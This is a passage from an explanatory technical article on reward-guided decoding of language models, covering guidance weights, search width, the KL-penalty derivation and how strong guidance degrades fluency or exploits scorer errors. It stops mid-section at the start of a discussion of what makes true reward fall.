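# Guidance strength, search width and the loss of fluency in guided decoding

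## What is guided decoding, and what can go wrong with it?

Guided decoding steers a language model, called the base model, as it writes, without retraining it. A second model, usually much smaller, scores each candidate for the next word. The decoding program multiplies that score by a chosen weight and adds the result to the base model's own score for the word. Researchers have used the method to make text less toxic, more cheerful, more formal or closer to what human raters prefer. Whoever runs the program can change the weight from one request to the next. But too high a weight ruins the text, and the second model sometimes gives the ruined text a high score.

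### How a language model picks the next word

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 20,000 entries or more. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and only three tokens can follow: "cold" with a logit of 2, "fine" with 1 and "delicious" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

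A decoding method then chooses the next token using these probabilities. Greedy search takes the most probable token, so it writes "cold" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "delicious" about once in eleven tries. A temperature setting, which divides the logits before the softmax, makes the draw more predictable (below 1) or more random (above 1). In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that greedy search can miss a good phrase because it opens with an unlikely word, and that always taking the most likely continuation tends to produce repetitive, predictable text. Some repetition is therefore present before anyone adds guidance.

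Pure sampling has the opposite weakness, because it sometimes draws a token that makes no sense. Most samplers therefore cut off what Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) call the "unreliable tail" of the distribution in *DExperts*. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, so it keeps more tokens when more of them are plausible. In the soup example, top-k with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 both exclude "delicious".

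Beam search looks a little further ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, extending all of them and retaining the most probable. With two beams, "The soup was cold" and "The soup was fine" are both kept after the first step, and the second can still end up more probable if it has a strong continuation. Best-of-n is cruder and often very effective. The base model writes n complete texts independently, a scorer rates them, and the program keeps the one with the highest rating. For example, it might sample four restaurant reviews and keep the most cheerful one.

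### Scoring text that is not finished

The scorer in best-of-n is usually a reward model, which evaluates an output for a given input and returns a signal of its quality (Wu, 2025, *Sailing by the Stars*). The common kind returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better, and the training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The resulting scores are sometimes wrong. In *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), a reward model trained on a standard set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons put the two answers in the right order about three times in four.

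Guided decoding needs a score after every token, before most of the text exists, which is harder to provide than a score for finished text. The ideal score is the value function. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the expected reward of the finished text if the base model continues alone from the current point. Suppose the reward is 1 for a favourable restaurant review and 0 for any other. If nine in ten of the base model's continuations of "The soup was delicious" result in favourable reviews, the value of that fragment is 0.9.

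Nobody can compute this exactly for real text, so practitioners train a prefix scorer to approximate it. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) takes finished texts with known labels, cuts each one off at every possible point, and trains a classifier to predict the final label from the fragment. Such a scorer can reward words that lead towards the desired attribute as well as words that display it. When steering towards the topic of space, *FUDGE* produced the phrase "mysterious ship" although "ship" was not on its list of space words, because the phrase leads easily to a word that is. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) also trains on every prefix and gives later prefixes more influence on the loss. Khanov and colleagues skip training on prefixes and score fragments with a reward model trained on whole responses. This is convenient, but the model has to extrapolate when it scores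 early fragments, because they differ from the responses it was trained on.

### One step of guided decoding

A single step, in the form that Khanov and colleagues use, runs as follows. The base model proposes its k most probable next tokens. The program appends each of them in turn to the text so far, and the scorer rates each of the k extended texts. Every candidate then receives the total

log-probability under the base model + λ × score of the extended text

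where λ is the guidance weight. The program picks the candidate with the highest total, or applies a softmax to the totals and samples. It appends the chosen token and starts again. (Some papers add the score to the logit instead. The outcome is the same, because logits and log-probabilities differ by a constant that the softmax removes.)

Here is the soup example with all three tokens as candidates and made-up values as scores:

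| Next token | Base log-probability | Base probability | Score | Guided probability, λ = 1 | Guided probability, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | −0.41 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| fine | −1.41 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| delicious | −2.41 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Guidance has a small effect at a weight of 1, but by 5 it has reversed the base model's ranking. With sampling, the change happens gradually as the weight rises, whereas greedy decoding switches abruptly from "cold" to "delicious" when the weight passes 2.5.

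The usual measure of how far guidance has moved the model is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy). For a single step it is

D = Σ π(z) · log( π(z) / π_ref(z) )

where π(z) is the guided probability of token z, π_ref(z) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as guidance piles probability onto tokens that the base model finds unlikely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the table the divergence is about 0.04 nats at λ = 1 and 1.15 nats at λ = 5, so five times the weight buys nearly thirty times the drift. It cannot pass 2.4 nats here, the figure for writing "delicious" every time.

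Mudgal and colleagues penalise this drift because they expect a model that strays too far to get worse at everything the reward does not measure. The divergence at each step adds to the total for the text. In their experiments, they keep the total below 10 nats per response because earlier work had found marked signs of overfitting to the reward above that level. Nine steps like the one at λ = 5 would exceed this limit. Real text drifts more slowly, since the leading candidates get similar scores at most steps and guidance then has little effect.

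### Two dials

The two settings that matter most are the guidance weight and the search width, which is the number of candidates the scorer compares at each step. These candidates may be single tokens, beams or longer blocks of text.

A narrow search limits the effect of a strong weight. If k is 2 in the soup example, "delicious" never reaches the scorer, so no weight can bring it back. Some methods have no weight. In blockwise best-of-K, which Mudgal and colleagues propose, the base model writes K continuations of a few tokens each, the program keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and the process repeats from there. Search width alone controls the strength of the guidance in this method, so raising K strengthens it as raising λ does in other methods.

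### Where the methods came from, and their notation

Weighted decoding, an old method, adds a bonus to the log-probabilities of favoured words. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, tested it on a small chat model with hand-written word features. The current line of work starts with PPLM, from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, who attached a word list or a one-layer classifier to the language model GPT-2. At each step, PPLM uses gradients to push the model's hidden activations, rather than its token scores, towards the wanted attribute, which is slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, adjusted the output probabilities instead. In their method, a small language model trained on labelled text predicts the next token under both the wanted and the unwanted label, and Bayes' rule turns the comparison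 into a score for every token in the vocabulary at once. FUDGE introduced the classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have the wanted attribute. DExperts, from Liu and colleagues, adds the difference between the logits of two small models, an "expert" tuned on desirable text and an "anti-expert" tuned on undesirable text. With reward-augmented decoding (RAD), controlled decoding and ARGS, the scorer became a reward model or an estimate of future reward, and the aim widened from single attributes such as sentiment to human preference in general.

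Almost every one of these papers has its own letter for the guidance weight.

| Method | What the weight multiplies | Symbol | Tokens in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | log-probability of the wanted class | ω | whole vocabulary, then a filter |
| FUDGE | log-probability that the finished text has the attribute | none, fixed at 1 | top 200 |
| DExperts | expert logits minus anti-expert logits | α | base model's top-k or nucleus |
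| RAD | predicted reward, between 0 and 1 | β | top k |
| Controlled decoding | estimated value | λ | whole vocabulary |
| ARGS | reward-model score | w | top k |

From here on, λ stands for the guidance weight, as it does in Mudgal and colleagues. Their objective is λ times the expected gain in value, minus the KL divergence. Dividing the objective by λ leaves the best policy unchanged and makes 1/λ the KL coefficient. A larger β means stronger steering in RAD, where β is the guidance weight, but weaker steering in much of the literature on fine-tuning with human preferences, where β is the KL coefficient.

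Values of λ also don't carry over from one method to another. Doubling every score and halving the weight changes nothing, so a weight of 2 on a reward between 0 and 1 is a different setting from a weight of 2 on an unbounded reward. A particular value has a special meaning only when the score is the log-probability of an attribute. A weight of 1 then corresponds to Bayes' rule, and the result is the base model's own distribution over texts with that attribute, provided the classifier is right. Yang and Klein point out that a larger multiplier would be trivial to add but would depart from Bayes' rule, and they leave it out. Krause and colleagues set theirs above 1 to push harder towards the wanted class.

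### Three ways the text goes bad

Strong guidance can make text incoherent. See and colleagues gave their chat model a bonus for rare words to make its conversation less bland. In one example, they gradually raised the bonus's weight for a reply to someone studying law. With no bonus, the model wrote "That sounds like a lot of fun!" At a weight of 3, it added a sensible follow-up question. At 7, it produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10, a string that begins "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui". The point of collapse differed from one example to the next, which makes it hard to choose a single safe weight in advance. The model was old and small by present standards, but later work also finds a useful range of guidance strengths followed by collapse.

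Repetition is easier to spot. Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards science from the opening words "The potato", using a list of science words as the scorer. Strengths up to 0.04 gave readable paragraphs. At 0.05 the text began repeating the word "experiment" in the second sentence, and at 0.1 it did so in the first. (These strengths are PPLM's gradient step sizes, not values of λ.) Another sample collapsed at 0.03, although the same setting had also produced a fluent paragraph about potato research.

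Milder cases can pass for good output. One sample that Khanov and colleagues use to show the benefits of ARGS answers a question about winter gloves. Seven of its eight sentences open with "They are also", and it calls the gloves durable three times. Plain greedy decoding produced only a claim not to understand the question, so a reader might still prefer the ARGS answer. But the guidance weight used for the sample was chosen because it gave the highest average reward on validation data, and that criterion does not penalise repetition.

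Guided decoding can also produce text that scores well because of flaws in the scorer. The proxy reward is the score that steers the decoding, and the true reward is the quality that score is meant to represent. See and colleagues wanted their chat model to ask more questions, so they gave a bonus to every word on a list of question words, including the question mark. A positive weight could then yield "What???????" or "Who? When? How?". Every token in these replies earns the full bonus, but nobody could answer them. Over-optimization means pushing the proxy reward up until the true reward stalls or falls.

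The potato text is another example of this. "Experiment" is on the science list, and the scorer raises the score for a listed word at every step, even if the word has already appeared, whereas Dathathri and colleagues wanted such a word at least once in the passage. They warn that steering by the attribute score alone soon leads to "adversarial or fooling examples", a term from image recognition for inputs that a classifier confidently labels as something people don't see in them. This kind of flaw is easy to see in a scorer that uses a word list, but a learned scorer's flaws usually first show up in the text that guided decoding produces.

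## Why does the guidance weight act as an inverse KL penalty?

Adding λ × score to each token's log-probability is the exact way to maximise the text's expected score minus a penalty of 1/λ for every nat of KL divergence from the base model. Raising the guidance weight λ therefore reduces the penalty for departing from the base model.

### The derivation for one token

Mudgal and colleagues prove this for a single step, and the proof takes little more than rearranging a sum. Write V(z) for the value of the text so far with token z added. The aim is to find the distribution π over next tokens that maximises

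J(π) = λ Σ π(z) V(z) − Σ π(z) log( π(z) / π_ref(z) )

The first sum is the expected value and the second is the KL divergence. Since λV(z) is the logarithm of exp(λV(z)), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = Σ π(z) log( π_ref(z) exp(λV(z)) / π(z) )

The numerators are not probabilities, because they don't sum to 1. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it:

π*(z) = π_ref(z) exp(λV(z)) / Z

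This is the tilted distribution, and the operation that produces it is reward tilting. Substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J reaches its maximum, log Z, only at π = π*. The logarithm of π*(z) is log π_ref(z) + λV(z) − log Z. The first two terms are the total from guided decoding, and the softmax removes the constant log Z.

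The same algebra shows how fast the two sides of the bargain grow. Let m be the expected value under π*. Differentiating with respect to λ gives

d(log Z)/dλ = m

dm/dλ = variance of V under π*

and, because the KL divergence of π* from the base model works out as λm − log Z,

d(KL)/dλ = λ × variance of V under π*

These are standard identities for an exponential family, which the tilted distributions form, as Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) note in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. Dividing the last line by the one before it leaves λ. At a weight of λ, a further small gain in expected value therefore increases the KL divergence by λ nats per unit of value. With λ = 10, a gain of 0.01 adds 0.1 nats, and a penalty of 1/10 per nat then rises by 0.01. The added penalty equals the gain, so the optimum for that penalty is at λ = 10.

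Yang and colleagues limit the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. They maximize expected reward subject to a divergence of at most Δ, and the solution is again a tilted distribution, with the one weight that makes the divergence equal Δ. Setting λ, a KL coefficient or Δ is therefore a way of choosing a point on the same curve.

At λ = 0, the tilted distribution equals the base model's distribution. As λ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the token with the highest value, however low its base probability, and the KL divergence tends to minus the logarithm of that base probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) describes the equivalent for fine-tuning, where maximising reward with no KL term turns the language model into a degenerate distribution.

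### How a rare token takes over

Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the scorer gives them values of 0, 0.2 and 1. The last column of the table shows the case where the scorer is wrong about the rare token, whose true value is 0.

| λ | Common token | Middle token | Rare token | Expected value, per the scorer | KL (nats) | True expected value if the rare token is worthless |
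|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.328 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.141 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.499 | 0.55 | 1.67 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.987 | 0.99 | 4.48 | 0.002 |

At λ = 1, the variance of the values is only 0.03, so another unit of weight adds little value and little KL divergence. By λ = 5, the variance has risen to 0.20 and the KL divergence is growing by about one nat per unit of weight. At λ = 10, the variance is back below 0.01 because the rare token has nearly all the probability and little is left to move. Someone who tried only weights of 1 and 2 on this example would conclude that guidance was safe and rather weak.

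Before guidance, the common token is 70 times as likely as the rare one, a lead of log 70, or 4.25 nats. The rare token's score is higher by 1, so the two become equally likely under guidance at λ = 4.25. With each further unit of weight, a token with the same score advantage could start out another 2.7 times rarer and still match the common one. At λ = 10, it could start out 22,000 times less likely. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them absurd in any given place, and at that weight a single large scoring error can be enough to make one of them more likely than the common token.

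Nothing in the derivation depends on the scores being right. If the rare token is really a stray fragment of another language, the true expected value peaks near λ = 3, is below its unguided level by λ = 5 and has all but vanished at λ = 10. The expected score climbs to 0.99 over the same range. In practice the harm is worse than an average suggests, since one such token ruins the sentence and everything after it has to continue from there. A limit on total KL doesn't exclude this: two of these tokens at λ = 10 cost about 9 nats, which fits under the 10 that Mudgal and colleagues allow for a whole response. (How much protection a KL limit does give is the subject of a later section.)

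### One token or the whole response

The objective above covers one token at a time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fine-tuning a model on human preferences, has an objective for whole responses: the expected reward of the finished text, minus 1/λ times the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete texts. The proof carries over with responses in place of tokens, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates it in a few lines. The optimum is

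π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y))

where y is a full response and r(y) its reward. Korbak and Perez read this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, when the score is the log-probability of an attribute, a weight of 10 counts the same piece of evidence ten times.

The two optima look alike, but sampling from the second one token by token requires a different score. The probability of writing z next is the total probability of all the responses that begin with the current text plus z. Summing the formula over those responses gives π_ref(z) times the average of exp(λr) over the base model's completions. The exact score for z is therefore

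(1/λ) log E[ exp(λr) ]

with the average taken over completions after z. This is a log-mean-exponential. The value function in controlled decoding is the plain mean, E[r]. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, both build on the log-mean-exponential form.

An example shows how much they can differ. Two tokens, A and B, are equally likely under the base model, and λ is 10. A always leads to a reward of 0.5. B leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to 0.

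| | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenwise (mean) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Sequence-level (log-mean-exponential) | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The mean is the expected reward if the base model finishes the text alone. But guidance continues after B, and at λ = 10 it raises the chance of the good ending from 0.3 to more than 0.999. Reaching that ending from B requires a KL divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, and a penalty of 1/10 per nat makes that 0.12. The value of B is therefore 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, as in the table. The log-mean-exponential is the highest expected reward obtainable from a given point after subtracting the KL penalty.

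If a single later token decides between B's two endings, the expected reward is 0.56 under the tokenwise rule and 0.99 under the sequence-level optimum. After subtracting the KL penalty, the figures are 0.51 and 0.81. The difference almost disappears at low weights, because the log-mean-exponential is then close to the mean plus λ/2 times the variance of the reward. In this example, both rules favour A until λ reaches about 1.7. The mean is therefore a reasonable substitute for the log-mean-exponential only when guidance is weak.

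Zhou and colleagues use a similar example to argue that controlled decoding is suboptimal. One branch gives a certain reward of 0.1, and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05. As λ grows, guidance by the mean always takes the certain 0.1, while the sequence-level optimum always gets the 1. They add that guidance by the mean can also produce a larger KL divergence if the base model rarely takes the certain branch. Their point about reward holds, but their KL comparison leaves out the 3 nats (log 20) that the optimum adds later by steering towards the one-in-twenty outcome. With those included, guidance by the mean has the larger KL only if the base model takes the certain branch less than a twentieth as often as the other.

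None of this makes the controlled-decoding theorem wrong. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenwise objective is more restrictive than the sequence-level objective, but they judge it by sequence-level reward and KL.

### Does the difference matter in practice?

Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on mathematics problems. Their method, Q♯, trains a scorer to predict the whole distribution of final rewards, from which the log-mean-exponential can be computed for any λ. They used a 1-billion-parameter scorer to guide two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The results below are for the older version.

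| Problems | Measure | Base model | Mean | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | Correct answers | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| GSM8K (grade school) | KL (nats) | – | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| MATH (competition) | Correct answers | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| MATH (competition) | KL (nats) | – | 15.27 | 7.14 |

The differences in accuracy are small and may not come from the formula. Q♯ also gathers fresh training texts while guidance is running and uses a different training loss. In the paper's tests on GSM8K, a second round of data collection added 1.2 points, twice the gap between the two methods in the table. On another task, finding a path through a star-shaped graph, the mean did about as well as Q♯. The first move almost entirely determines the outcome there, so the two scores should agree on which first move is right.

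The gap in KL is bigger, and there is a mathematical explanation. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is the probability of success. If two tokens lead to success 80% and 90% of the time, then at λ = 10 the mean multiplies the odds in favour of the better token by 2.7, whereas the exact rule multiplies them by 1.125, the ratio of 90 to 80. Guidance by the mean thus increases KL by strongly preferring one token over another when both are fine. Its preference between poor tokens is weaker than the exact rule's. With success rates of 1% and 5%, the mean multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the exact rule multiplies them by 5.

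As λ rises further, the exact rule converges to the base model's own distribution over correct answers. Its KL divergence can't exceed minus the logarithm of the base model's success rate, which is 0.69 nats for a problem that the base model solves half the time. Guidance by the mean keeps changing until it always takes the top-scoring token. This fits Zhou and colleagues' results on GSM8K. As they raised the weight, the KL divergence under guidance by the mean rose sharply and accuracy fell below that of the unguided model, while Q♯ stayed stable.

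FUDGE, the attribute classifier of Yang and Klein, follows the exact log-mean-exponential rule when the classifier is perfect and the weight is 1. Its score is the logarithm of a probability, so it averages first and then takes the logarithm. The version that Mudgal and colleagues call CD-FUDGE predicts the average reward, so when the reward is itself a log-probability, it takes the logarithm before averaging.

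### Why most methods settle for an approximation

Computing the exact score requires summing over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the text, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. They instead train a reward model on unfinished texts and use its score to tilt the next-token probabilities. They prove that each step then follows a ratio of two different RLHF optima, one for texts of the current length and one for texts a token shorter. The resulting policy is not equivalent to any single RLHF policy, but they accept this so that the method runs in reasonable time.

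Estimating the score from samples is also difficult, because rare outcomes dominate the average at high weights. If one in a thousand completions after a token has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the token's mean reward is 0.001, but its log-mean-exponential at λ = 10 is 0.31. A few hundred sampled completions would probably miss the good one and put the score at 0. Conversely, a single completion that the reward model wrongly rates at 1 can raise a worthless token's score to 0.31 or more. The sequence-level objective is better to optimise when the reward is right, but it puts more weight on the reward model's rarest mistakes.

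A reward that accrues token by token, such as a penalty for each repetition, does not remove the need to look ahead. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show this in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* for text in which each token depends on a fixed window of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local contributions. The exact probability of the next token is the base probability, times exp(λ × its immediate reward), times a look-ahead factor. They compute that factor by working backwards from the end of the text and adding up the exponentiated rewards still to come. Tilting and renormalising at each step without it gives a different distribution. Yang and colleagues cover the case in which tokens are independent of each other. The factor is then the same for every candidate and cancels, so tilting one token at a time is exact. In real text, later tokens depend on earlier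 ones, so the factor doesn't cancel.

### Comparing weights across papers

The guidance weight λ affects a tilted distribution only through the product of λ and the difference between two candidates' scores, so the range of the scores matters as much as λ.

Deng and Raffel use rewards from 0 to 1, so a weight of 5 can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e⁵, about 150. The reward model in ARGS has no such bounds, and the average response scores 6.87 at a weight of 1.5. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses a newer reward model, and one of the methods it tests has a quality threshold of 12 on that model's scale. Even within controlled decoding, the reward range varies between experiments. For response length, the reward is the logarithm of the length as a fraction of 1,024 tokens, so doubling the length adds 0.69. For helpfulness,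 the reward is the log-probability from a classifier.

The effect of the weight also depends on whether the score is a probability or its logarithm. If two tokens have a 0.1% and a 10% chance of leading to a polite reply, and the weight is 1, using the probability multiplies the odds in favour of the second token by 1.1, while using the log-probability multiplies them by 100. For chances of 50% and 100%, the factors are 1.6 and 2. The choice of score therefore makes little difference between promising tokens but a large one between unpromising tokens.

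*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model as the scorer. The reward for each token is the log-probability that this model gives it, and the weight is 1/β, whereas Rashid and colleagues use β. The size of the log-probabilities also depends on a separate scaling constant from the scorer's training, so two such scorers may need different weights for the same effect.

Khanov and colleagues label the base model's term in their formula only "LM". Rashid and colleagues describe this term as a log-probability, while *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* describes it as a raw logit. The difference matters only in a beam search, where the candidates extend different texts. Logits differ from log-probabilities by an amount that is constant for any one partial text but varies between texts, so a program that adds up raw logits will rank the beams wrongly.

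The weight alone is therefore a poor measure of guidance strength. Reward and KL divergence are a better basis for comparison, so Mudgal and colleagues vary the weight and plot one against the other.

### Greedy decoding follows a different rule

The link between λ and a KL penalty depends on sampling from the tilted distribution. ARGS-greedy, the main version of ARGS, instead takes the candidate with the highest total. This is the most probable token under that distribution, not a sample from it, so the link does not hold.

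Splitting the KL divergence into two parts makes the objective J a sum of three terms: λ times the expected value, the expected log-probability under the base model, and the entropy of π, which measures how spread out π is. Greedy selection maximises the sum of the first two and ignores the entropy. Without the entropy term, spreading probability over several tokens has no benefit, so putting it all on one token is always optimal.

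In the three-token example, greedy decoding produces the common token at every weight below 4.25 and the rare token at every weight above, but never the middle one. Just past the switch, at λ = 4.3, sampling would produce the rare token 35% of the time, while greedy decoding produces it every time. At the switch, greedy decoding's KL divergence from the base model jumps from 0.36 to 4.6 nats. It is already 0.36 nats at λ = 0, because always producing the most likely token departs from the base model's distribution.

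ARGS-stochastic, the sampling version, divides the totals by a temperature τ before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising the base probabilities to the power 1/τ and using a guidance weight of w/τ, where w is the weight in the ARGS formula. At the settings Khanov and colleagues chose, w = 1.5 and τ = 0.7, the effective weight is about 2.1 and the base distribution is sharper than the original. As τ approaches zero, 1/τ and w/τ grow without limit and the method becomes ARGS-greedy. Readers therefore need to know the temperature as well to interpret a weight.

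Khanov and colleagues found that greedy selection earned a higher average reward than sampling, 6.87 against 6.56, but with less varied wording within each text (0.67 against 0.77 on a scale where 1 means no repeated phrases). The two scored practically the same on how well the text fits its prompt. Rashid and colleagues ran the same comparison with their own reward model and did not find that sampling lowered the reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, sampling scored 2.36 against 2.06 for greedy selection, and on a general instruction-following set the two tied at 0.21. Each average comes from 100 texts, with a standard error of about 0.2 on the summaries, so these results don't show that sampling is better, but they suggest that the advantage of greedy selection in ARGS may not carry over to other scorers.

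## How does strong guidance exploit a flawed scorer?

Strong guidance shifts probability towards text the scorer rates highly, which includes the text it overrates most. The harm depends less on how large the scorer's errors are than on which text they favour. Errors unrelated to quality only make guidance less effective. True reward falls when guidance favours overrated text that is worse than the text it displaces, and the common flaws of prefix scorers produce errors of this kind.

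### Where the errors come from

Most scorers learn from comparisons, some of which are wrong because raters disagree or misread. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, simulated these errors by drawing labels at random, with the better answer more likely to win when its lead was larger. About a third of their 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. Reward models trained on the noisy labels still improved with more data, and the curve had much the same shape as without noise. Random noise therefore seems to slow learning more than it distorts it, though this result doesn't extend to a bias that all raters share.

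Text unlike the training data is a bigger problem. A reward model learns from answers that people or language models plausibly wrote, and nothing in its training settles what it should do with a string that no one would write. Nor can anyone check all such strings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* describes an exhaustive test of ten reward models, but only on replies one token long, because the number of longer replies grows too fast. (The 2025 paper ranks every possible reply to a prompt by its score.)

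Scorers also rely on surface features. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn that length is good without limit, and selecting for its score then lengthens answers past the point where length helps. They had seen optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been better. The word lists from the first section rely on surface features alone.

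Many scorers also don't measure fluency. A classifier for topic or sentiment learns from texts that are nearly all fluent, so fluency doesn't help it tell the labels apart, and its training doesn't teach it to lower its score when the grammar breaks down.

The remaining source of error is peculiar to guided decoding: a scorer that has only ever seen finished texts has to rate unfinished ones.

### Scores for unfinished text

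Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to comparisons of complete responses may give incomplete ones any score at all. The usual training loss for a pair of answers is

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Only the scores of finished answers appear in it. Suppose each token contributes the amount by which the score changes when it arrives. The comparisons constrain the total over the whole answer, and infinitely many sets of contributions add up to the same total. In the paper's extreme example, every token contributes 0 except the last, which contributes everything. This model ranks finished answers perfectly, but decoding with it is unguided until the final token.

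The theorem concerns what the loss permits, but a real network carries over some of what it learned from whole answers, so its scores for fragments are unreliable rather than arbitrary. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary reward models on the openings of pairs of answers. The models gave the higher score to the opening of the answer that people preferred in full 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, where guessing would give 50%. Part of this shortfall is because five tokens reveal little about which answer will turn out better. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 compared the fragments in place of human judges, they agreed with the final preference less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens.

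Rashid and colleagues compared a reward model with two human judges on 40 pairs of summaries. The model agreed with the judges on 80% of the complete pairs and 43–50% of the truncated ones, but each figure is based on at most ten pairs. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that a fragment cut off in the middle of a word looks badly written, so it can score below a worse fragment that stops in a better place.

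Xie and colleagues found that the gap between the two scores widens as the text gets longer. This is mildly reassuring because, with a fixed λ, it makes guidance weakest at the start, where the scores are least reliable.

To avoid the problem, Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in each comparison to the same length and train their scorer on the fragments. They assume that the better answer also has the better opening. The table compares their scorer with ARGS, which uses a reward model trained on whole responses. Both guided methods choose tokens greedily, so sampling doesn't explain the difference.

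| Task | Measure | Unguided | ARGS | Prefix-trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Reward | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.06 |
| Dialogue | Reward | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| General instructions | Reward | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| English–German translation | BLEU | 31.7 | 29.4 | 33.2 |

The rewards came from a separate reward model that did not guide the decoding. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Translation is the only task here in which ARGS did worse than no guidance, and misleading prefix scores could cause this. But each BLEU figure has a margin of error of around 3.5 points, which is larger than the gap between either guided method and unguided decoding. The summaries are stronger evidence for training on prefixes, while the dialogue task shows no benefit under greedy decoding.

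Training the scorer on prefixes also introduces errors. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, construct a case with three comparisons. The best answer beats a second answer, which beats each of two poor answers that open the same way as the best. That shared opening has one win and two losses against the second answer's opening, so the scorer prefers the second answer's opening. A scorer can thus underrate a common opening because the answers that usually follow it are poor.

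The paper similarly criticizes controlled decoding because its value function can score an opening that always leads to a decent answer higher than one that leads to either the best answer or a bad one. This is the gap between the mean and the log-mean-exponential described in the previous section, so it counts as an error only if guidance continues after the opening.

### Why noise alone only wastes guidance

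To see which errors are dangerous, write the score as s = r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the scorer's error. Tilting by λ multiplies each base probability by exp(λr) × exp(λe). Suppose that under the base model r and e are independent and normally distributed, with variances Var(r) and Var(e). Tilting a normal distribution in this way moves its mean up by λ times its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. The two factors act separately, so

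rise in true reward = λ × Var(r)

rise in error = λ × Var(e)

KL divergence = λ² × (Var(r) + Var(e)) / 2

If both variances are 1 and λ is 2, the score rises by 4 and the true reward by 2, at a cost of 4 nats. A perfect scorer at the same weight would produce the same rise of 2 for only 2 nats. Half of the apparent improvement is false and half of the KL divergence buys nothing, yet the true reward keeps climbing however far λ goes. For a KL divergence of K, the gain in true reward is

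ρ × (standard deviation of r) × √(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true reward. A noisier scorer makes the climb slower but can't reverse it.

Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by calculating the expected true reward of a text with a given score. If the error is independent and normal, the expected true reward exceeds its average by a fixed share, Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e)), of the score's lead over the average score. This share is always positive, so under this assumption selecting for higher scores always raises expected true reward. But true reward fell in their experiments, so they inferred that another kind of error was involved.

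### What makes true reward fall

The previous section gave the rate at which the expected score rises with λ, which is its variance. The same differentiation for the true reward gives

rate of change of expected r = variance of r + covariance of r and e

with both terms taken under the tilted distribution. Independent errors have zero covariance, at every weight. A fall requires the covariance to be negative and larger than the variance, which means that the texts the scorer overrates most must be worse than the others now in play. There are three common routes to this.

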